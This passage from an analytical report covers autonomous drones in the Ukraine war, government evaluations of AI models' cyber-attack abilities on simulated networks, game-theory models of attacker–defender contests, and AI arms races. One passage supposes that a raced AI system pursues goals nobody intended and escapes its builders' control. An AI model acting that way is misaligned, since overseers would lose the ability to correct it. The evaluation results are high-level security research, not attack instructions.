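
The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is much weaker. According to a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, reported in June 2026, Ukraine tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. After switching to a "Terminator mode", they reportedly cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without anyone approving the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed the claim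 and officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine bans the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Ukrainian units openly use AI to steer drones over the last few hundred metres, so the ban presumably concerns the decision to strike.

The article calls the test, if confirmed, the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people. That overlooks a 2021 report by United Nations experts on Libya, which described Turkish-made drones programmed to attack retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The experts did not establish that the drones had killed anyone.

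In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a Russian drone that detects and selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Stepanenko reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in test groups of two to six. This too is one side's account of its enemy's equipment. Ukraine's own "mothership", which carries two attack drones up to 300 km, can supposedly find and strike targets by itself, but Stepanenko considered it unclear how autonomous it really is.

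It is well established that drones steer themselves to targets people have chosen, and that both armies are testing software that could choose targets. Such software has plausibly already killed people, but this is unconfirmed. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because a video of a strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Kempkey and colleagues state that nobody has yet observed fully autonomous swarms in operational use. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

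### Spread to smaller states and armed groups

Cheap drones give smaller armies abilities that used to require expensive aircraft and experienced pilots. Fortune (2022) reported that infantry soldiers could learn to use the new semi-autonomous drones with a little training, whereas a Predator, the large American drone, costs tens of millions of dollars. Small states can also now buy drones from countries with war experience. For example, Russia's state arms company, Rostec, presented the Molniya drone for export at an exhibition in Belarus in June 2026.

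Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars other than those between great powers spread military skills in two main ways. Members of armed groups travel to a war zone to train, or a state sends weapons and instructors to a group it supports. Anyone can download image-recognition software, but experienced fighters also know how to use a drone under fire and get it past enemy defences.

Armies also copy captured drones. The United States copied Iran's Shahed to make its own attack drone, LUCAS, and analysts fear that Iran could do the same with captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis in Yemen or Hezbollah in Lebanon. Iranian designs are already being tested in Ukraine, and the lessons are used in weapons that Iran later gives these groups.

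Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the attacks increased before those reports, so Ukrainian training can't explain the growth. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in 2024. The group had been making its own drones since 2019, and the help apparently played only a modest role.

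The paper concludes that human skill has spread this way so far, but AI has not. It judges that training in war zones is already likely to make terrorist attacks more successful, but unlikely to make groups attempt more of them. It considers deadlier attacks a realistic possibility once AI spreads through the same channels. It does not estimate how large these changes would be. A cartel whose rivals have no jammers gains little from on-board guidance, so AI may spread to armed groups mainly as police and armies start jamming their drones.

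### Objections and replies

The first legal objection to letting drones choose targets is that nobody can predict well enough what they will attack. Commanders have to judge the danger to civilians in advance, but software trained on one part of the front may do badly elsewhere, and machine vision gets worse in fog and poor light.

Supporters of autonomous drones can argue that a commander can limit a drone to certain types of target, areas and times. A drone that attacks only tanks, in an area that civilians have left, may be more predictable than artillery fire into the same area. Human pilots also make mistakes when they are tired or frightened. This argument is fairly convincing for tanks but much weaker for people, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone must do more than match a human shape to recognise them.

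A second problem is deciding who is accountable for a wrongful killing. Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as candidates. Commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use, so one who releases such a drone over a busy village has no excuse. The difficult case is when a careful commander makes sensible use of a well-tested drone and it still kills a civilian. There may be no individual to convict, but the same is true when a missile malfunctions, and the state can still pay compensation. Lost evidence is a more practical problem, because a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator log. An army could record who launched the drone and with what settings, though this would not show what the drone detected.

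Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that machines decide in microseconds while human control can take minutes or longer, so a country that refuses to use AI for decisions will lose to an enemy that uses it. He has a commercial interest in selling drones, but his argument has force when the target is an incoming drone, which arrives quickly and has nobody on board. It has less force for attacks on soldiers in a trench, who usually stay there for more than a minute. If both sides automate their responses, software could also escalate a clash before anyone can stop it, which Small Wars Journal compares to a "flash crash".

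Jamming is a stronger military reason for autonomy than speed, because a pilot who loses the link to a drone can no longer direct it or choose its target. Software that steers the drone to a target the pilot has already locked onto solves this only if the pilot can find the target before losing contact. Where jamming begins earlier, an army has to control the drone by cable, give up the strike or let the software search for the target.

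Supporters also argue that guidance could protect their own soldiers. If it cuts the number of drones needed per target, crews spend less time near the front, where the enemy hunts them. For a country under invasion this is a serious moral reason to use it, and Azhnyuk says that if Ukraine loses, "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI". But an army that risks fewer of its own people may also attack more often, and civilians would still be in danger even if its soldiers were safer.

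Azhnyuk's argument best supports the drones his company makes now, which already provide much of the protection from jamming while pilots still choose the target. To justify removing the pilot's choice, an army would need to show how many more valid targets it would hit and how many more people it would kill by mistake. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has published such figures, and United Nations talks have not produced binding rules requiring them.

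## AI in cyber attack and cyber defence

Attackers and defenders of computer networks both start by looking for flaws in the software. Once a flaw is found, the defender has to install a patch, an update that removes the flaw, on every machine. An attacker needs one machine without the patch and an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner has not allowed.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, on a set of recently disclosed software flaws. Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such discoveries are useful for both attack and defence. OpenAI said it was telling the software's maintainers about the two flaws.

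Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a model that has only the first is more useful to a defender than to an attacker. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures the second skill on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government bodies that test advanced AI models, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% but never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. OpenAI says that Astra has since achieved a perfect score, so defenders can no longer count on the most advanced models being poor at exploitation.

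### How fast the capability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. In its shorter tests, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and estimates the time for the rest. It uses each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that was 16 minutes.

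In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the first rate, tasks would become about 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the second almost 6 times. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

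The trend before those two models does not depend on any single result, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

The estimate depends much more on how much computing each model is allowed to use. AISI had capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the task length for the best models went from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper (AISI's *More compute, more capability*). The results under the higher cap are the better guide to danger, because attackers choose their own budgets. However, the longest task in the suite that spring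 was 12 hours long, so the 14-hour figure is presumably partly an extrapolation.

AISI also builds simulated company networks and instructs models to attack them. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking control of the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that this attack is easier than a real one, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Still, no model completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

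| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial network | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July–August | The Last Ones | The two strongest closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
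| July–August | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

AISI built a much harder test, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The test network has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that watches for attacks. AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target systems without human help. AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and the models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2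 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI calls these results a lower bound, since better tools, more money or a human helper could improve them. That is a reasonable claim about the models, but several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network also had no cloud services, which most real companies rely on.

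Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points seem right. Companies without staff watching their networks should worry most, since Zero Energy had no one watching either, and that is probably the similarity that matters most.

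Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real software systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

Open-weight models trail closed models by a few months in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on its tests in June 2026, performs about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Kimi K3 also falls within the newer range. In July it averaged 17 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from attempting attacks. Its developer, Moonshot AI, later released the weights, according to TechInformed's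 *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The gap of four to seven months directly measures how long cyber skills take to spread, but AISI warned that it does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump.

### The NSA's trials of Mythos

The National Security Agency protects American military networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has two uses for a model that finds security flaws. It kept experimental access to Anthropic's Mythos after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which appears to reprint a New York Times report, senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected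 foreign networks. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, a summary of the same reporting, names the countries as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

This argument is stronger for defence than for offence. If a rival's model can find flaws in the Pentagon's software and the Pentagon has no comparable model, those flaws stay open. American experts estimate that China is perhaps six months or less behind in advanced models, so this could happen soon. On offence, the United States would fail to collect intelligence, which is a real loss but would not expose its own networks.

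How much weaker the United States would have been without Mythos also depends on which other models it could have used. By August, four released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and OpenAI, whose models solved Zero Energy in December, was already a Pentagon supplier. AISI has not published a result for Mythos on Zero Energy. The officials who wanted to keep Mythos may have had good evidence that it was better, but the NSA has not published any of its results.

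The NSA's two jobs can also conflict. If Mythos finds a flaw in a program that both American and Chinese offices use, the agency can report it, which protects both, or keep it secret and use it. The American government weighs such cases through a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In April 2017 unknown hackers published an NSA exploit for a Windows flaw that the agency had kept secret, and the next month someone used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea. Capable models probably make secrecy riskier, because as more of them search the same program, someone else is more likely to find the same flaw.

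### What faster patching changes

Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry spread, but many owners had not installed it. A simple model shows how much such delays matter. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining machines every h days, and that a working exploit appears E days after the patch. The average time for which a machine lacks the patch while attackers have the exploit is:

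average exposure = (h ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−E/h), where ln 2 is about 0.693

With h = 30, the first part of the formula is about 43 days. Half of the machines are patched by day 30, so if an exploit appears that day, the average exposure is about 22 days per machine. If AI helps attackers produce the exploit by day 5, the average rises to about 39 days. The next table shows the average exposure at other patching speeds.

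| Time to patch half of the remaining machines | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on the day of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 days | 39 days | 43 days |
| 15 days | 5 days | 17 days | 22 days |
| 7 days | half a day | 6 days | 10 days |
| 1 day | almost none | about an hour | 1.4 days |

Defenders can offset faster attackers without speeding up as much. In this example, attackers became six times faster, but owners who cut their own time from 30 days to about 18 would be back at 22 days of exposure. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, which is close to the bottom row.

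Averages don't show how long the slowest computers stay unpatched, and an attacker may need only one. If an organisation has 1,000 computers and the number unpatched halves every 30 days, about one is still unpatched after 300 days. If the number halves every 7 days, this takes 70 days. The model also assumes that owners eventually patch everything, but some old equipment can't be patched. Haigh advises taking those systems offline.

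Fast patching has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An organisation that installs every update within the hour has little time to notice a bad one. Fast patching also doesn't help before a patch exists. If attackers find a flaw first, systems are exposed from the day the attackers start using it until somebody notices and writes a fix. AI that searches for flaws can help defenders most in these cases.

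### The ratio R

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses game theory to study the same contest. An attacker and a defender each choose how much to invest in AI, and the result is a probability that the attacker gets in. His ratio R is the effect of a little more attacking AI on that probability, divided by the effect of a little more defensive AI. If R is above 1, an extra unit of effort does more for the attacker. At the starting point, before either side has invested:

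R₀ = αN^ρ ÷ [δ₀ × s × (1 + γ(N − 1))]

- α is how much the attacker's first investment in AI strengthens an attack.
- N is the number of "attack surfaces", meaning places an attacker can try, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts.
- δ₀ is how effective the defender's AI is before the attacker adapts to it.
- s is the breadth of the warning signals that the defender collects.
- γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a signal on one surface helps to detect an attack on another.
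- ρ also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how thinly the defender's attention spreads as surfaces multiply.

Suppose that α is 1, δ₀ × s is 2 and ρ is 1. With a single surface, R₀ is 0.5, which favours the defender. With ten surfaces whose signals are not connected, R₀ is 5. If γ is 0.5, R₀ falls to about 0.9, and if every signal helps on every surface, it returns to 0.5. For example, an odd login on a laptop might mean nothing by itself, but it matters if the same person has just opened a suspicious email. Bono concludes that connecting such signals can matter more than buying more AI.

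R rises when attacking models get stronger, when the defender's attention is spread thinner, and when there are more surfaces whose signals the defender can't connect. It also rises as the defender invests, because the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI, for example by learning to evade a detector, and this second effect is worth more when there is more defence to weaken. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount. Each extra unit of defensive spending still lowers the chance of a breach if the attacker's effort stays the same, but an early lead for the defender can shrink.

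Bono has not measured any of the six quantities, so his formula does not establish whether R is above 1 today. AISI's tests measure something close to α, and they show it rising quickly. But better models also raise δ₀, and if both double, R₀ does not change. Nobody has a comparable series of tests for defenders, and Zero Energy left them out. R also compares only the effects of effort, so an attacker who has very low costs, or who badly wants one target, may get in even when R is below 1.

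### Defenders in the long run, attackers during the transition

The main argument that AI will eventually favour defenders is that they can search for flaws first. A developer has the source code and can run a model over it before selling the product. If a thorough search costs a few hundred dollars, the developer can afford to look for the flaws an attacker would find. A patch removes the flaw for good once installed, so an exploit loses its value as owners patch their systems. Defenders can also use AI to connect signals, which would raise γ and lower R.

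A search for software flaws may need repeating within months, because programmers keep adding code and a stronger AI model may find flaws in old code that a weaker one missed. Bono adds that attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders must turn each finding into a change that does not interrupt the business. Under certain conditions, his model has a single long-run outcome, which can favour either side. If attackers wear down defences quickly, both sides spend heavily and the attackers keep an advantage.

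Attackers may gain during the transition because the systems already in use are slow to replace. Hospitals and water companies run software written long before these AI models existed, and replacing it takes years, while AISI measures AI progress in months. AI can also find flaws faster than a small maintenance team can fix them. In Bono's model, a defender who invests late reaches the same final state as one who invests early but suffers more breaches on the way. A slow transition therefore does permanent harm even if defenders win in the end.

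Defenders have some time if they use the best closed models before open-weight models catch up. Suppose a software developer uses a new model to find a flaw and releases a patch at once, and owners patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days. After four months about 6% of machines are still unpatched, and after seven months fewer than 1%. This is the reason for giving defenders early access to a model. Early access helps only with flaws that defenders find, and only on machines that receive the patch.

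The head start also protects less against states than against ordinary criminals. An intelligence agency may build its own model or get into a closed one. The group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 got into a closed model in 2025, when it used Claude for espionage. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it does not specify how much the AI contributed.

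The argument about the transition is the better supported of the two, because slow patching and old equipment are familiar problems and the models are already capable. The long-run argument is plausible for large software companies, which can search their code continually and send out updates automatically. It is much weaker for programs that volunteers maintain and for equipment whose maker has gone out of business, because a model may find the flaw but nobody has the job of fixing it.

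## How an arms race between states sustains itself

The National Security Agency has tested Mythos both for repairing American networks and for breaking into foreign ones. An official in Beijing who reads about this cannot tell which purpose matters more, and would be prudent to prepare for break-ins. If China then builds a similar tool, officials in Washington face the same problem, so both governments may keep spending even if neither wants a conflict.

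### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, and any navy that could do that could also cut off Germany's trade.

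Jervis explained the dilemma with two games. The first, the Stag Hunt, comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. The table applies this to two countries, with 4 points for the best outcome and 1 for the worst.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
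| **A arms** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but A will take that risk only if it trusts B enough. Let p be the probability that B holds back. A can expect 4p + 1(1 − p) points from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from arming, so holding back is better only if p is above one half. If being caught unarmed were a disaster worth −5 points instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5% sure that B would hold back. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else.

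The second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, swaps the 3s and 4s, so each country most prefers to arm while the other does not. Arming is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both countries arm and get 2 points each, when they would have had 3 if neither had armed. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to play repeatedly, because each can later punish the other for cheating. People who think a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance are in effect describing a Prisoner's Dilemma, while those who want an agreement tend to assume a Stag Hunt.

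States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis's example is the American argument over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

The dilemma is also worse when attack is easier than defence or when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and it is worst when both are true. Missile submarines were unusually reassuring because they are poor at hunting other missile submarines, so one side could build more without forcing the other to respond. Most military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds a software flaw helps both those who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it, and other countries cannot inspect the code. Interceptor drones are a partial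 exception, since a short-range drone built to hit other drones is of little use in an invasion.

### Richardson's equations

Jervis's games describe a single choice, or the same choice repeated. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described how two arsenals grow over time. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations as:

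dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change.

- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure "fatigue", the way the cost of existing arms discourages a country from buying more.
- g and h measure grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has nothing.

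The arsenals settle at a steady level if ab > kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. The first country's level is then (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl). If the two countries are identical, this simplifies to g ÷ (a − k). In the table, a and g are 1 and both arsenals start at zero.

| Reaction k | Level after 5 years | Level after 20 years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 10 |
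| 1.1 | 6.5 | 63.9 | Never |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the reaction but makes the final arsenals five times as large. The last two rows are also close at the start, with levels of 1.8 and 2.2 after two years, so someone studying the first few budgets could easily mistake a race that will settle for one that will not.

The condition for a runaway arms race, ab > kl, does not include grievances, so two contented countries can still race, according to the university lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. With k at 1.1 and g at −1, both countries disarm if they start below a level of 10, but arm without limit if they start above it. Richardson concluded that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

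Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He estimated that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million a year. Spending above that figure rose from £4 million in 1909 to £94 million in 1913, roughly doubling every year, as the model predicts for an unstable race. But the test used only four data points, and he assumed that both alliances reacted in the same way.

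Later evidence is weaker. Smith reports that most surveys find little sign of stable equations of this type in military spending. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. He also points out that domestic causes, such as a powerful arms industry, can produce steady exponential growth, so two rising budgets do not prove that either country is reacting to the other.

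Richardson's equations are still useful for AI. Commercial investors pay for much of the research, so a country's armed forces can improve their AI without bearing the full cost. This lowers a, the restraint that cost puts on arming. If a falls from 1 to 0.8 for both states while k, the strength of each state's reaction to its rival's arms, stays at 0.9, a race that would have settled no longer does. It is harder to decide what x, a state's level of arms, should measure, because nobody can count AI as they count warships.

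### A race with a finishing line

Richardson's race has no end point. Some people expect AI to have one, because the first team to build an extremely capable system might gain a decisive advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race to find out how much safety the competitors would give up. They made the following assumptions:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
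- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 point if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's system works. At a hostility e of 0, it does not mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

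A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But its system also becomes riskier in the 1/n of cases when it would have won anyway, a loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions as their number n or their hostility e rises.

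The next table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2 to work out the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams without it cannot adjust their risks to their position. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind. In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a leader far enough ahead takes no risks.

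Adding teams does not always increase the danger. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the importance of skill (µ) at 6 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

Nobody has measured µ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every team knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. The result on information is a problem for arms control, because inspections work by revealing what each side has. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make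 it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach an agreement.

### The race premise in the Pentagon's memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, which ordered "any lawful use" clauses, also set the American military's AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that speed wins. Hegseth told his staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

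Hegseth turned this premise into orders. The Pentagon must be able to install the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. His list of potential blockers includes testing and certification. Thirty days is very little time for a thorough test, given that Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months preparing a single simulated network for its cyber evaluations.

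Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumes the race exists without arguing for it. The memo's text supports her, since it refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but names no country and describes no foreign system, although a classified annex may do so. Hegseth attributes the race to commercial innovation in the American private sector, which is a reason to adopt AI quickly whatever China does.

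Jervis found a similar gap in a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did. He recommended building and never mentioned that neither country might build. Hegseth likewise weighs American speed against American caution without asking whether both sides could go more slowly.

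Congress has been more balanced. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from INSS at the Pentagon's National Defense University, both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill directed the defence secretary to adopt commercial AI and to set up teams to oversee and assess the models.

### Are the two countries racing?

Spending figures only partly show whether the United States and China are reacting to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that arms races normally involve unusually fast growth in military spending, whereas AI took less than 1% of the American defence budget. The Pentagon has since become more ambitious, requesting $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, but that includes the drones and boats themselves as well as their software.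 China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Such steady growth looks more like a long-term plan than a reaction to the United States, though the official figures probably omit a good deal of spending and do not list AI separately.

The evidence from China is mixed, but some of it suggests military competition, at least in research. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms. Zhousidun, a dataset for recognising parts of American and allied destroyers, looks like a direct response to a rival's weapons.

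The evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public behaviour that obviously suggests it is trying to get there first. Chinese companies also give away the weights of strong models, which would be strange in a secret weapons programme. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance whom they quote, says that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. However, public behaviour is not conclusive, because a government hiding a programme would behave in much the same way.

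American policy is inconsistent too. A government determined to win at all costs would hardly let China buy H200 chips.

Estimates of the American lead depend on what they compare. The American experts who think China is six months or less behind in models also think it is several years behind in making advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, and that the figures come from people who profit from them. This argument is too strong for models, since British government testers found Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It applies much better to claims about military strength, because neither army publishes which AI systems it uses or how well they work.

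A lead in models also does little to help an army that takes longer to install them than the lead lasts. If American models are six months ahead and the Pentagon needs a year to approve one, its soldiers could be using older technology than their opponents. This is the best justification for Hegseth's 30-day rule, though testing models faster would serve the same purpose as weakening the tests.

### The case for racing to win

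The strongest argument for racing is that a rival's victory would be hard to reverse. A country that fell far behind might have vulnerable networks and outmatched weapons, and it could not count on the winner's restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, so democracies should build it first. He also expected a comfortable lead to improve safety, because the leader could give up part of it to spend time on alignment. He thought such a lead could let the United States oversee an international safety agreement.

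The race model partly supports this. When capabilities are public, a leader with a large enough advantage takes every precaution, but one only slightly ahead takes few, and six months is a small advantage. On this view, a leader that slowed down unilaterally would weaken its position and also create danger, because its lead would shrink and it would be more tempted to cut corners.

Supporters also fear that if strict rules hold back American companies, those companies will lose customers, and other countries may build their armies and industries around Chinese models that anyone can modify. Their argument is most convincing for defence. An army cannot protect itself from swarms of guided drones by limiting its own use of AI, and a government whose rival can find flaws in its software has to find and fix them before the rival uses them.

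### How racing can defeat itself

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why a race to superintelligence could leave the United States worse off. One is that it might lose. Another is that spies might copy the leading system, so winning would bring only a brief advantage.

The second danger is war. If each side believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, striking first may seem prudent. AI makes this worse because the two sides may judge their relative strength differently, and both may expect to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless, but less hard if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

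The third danger is that the winner loses control of what it has built. Developing a powerful system without regard to safety is quicker than developing a safe one, so a race favours whoever takes less care. If the system then pursues goals that nobody intended, beating China to it would be no consolation. A lead makes people safer only if the government uses it to slow down and work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

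These objections are weaker against ordinary military AI than against superintelligence. Better translation for intelligence analysts is unlikely to provoke a preventive war or escape human control. Aschenbrenner and his critics are arguing about a system that does not yet exist, whereas Hegseth's memorandum is mostly about installing current systems, where the most likely harm from haste is failures like the one at Minab.

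### Is "arms race" the right name?

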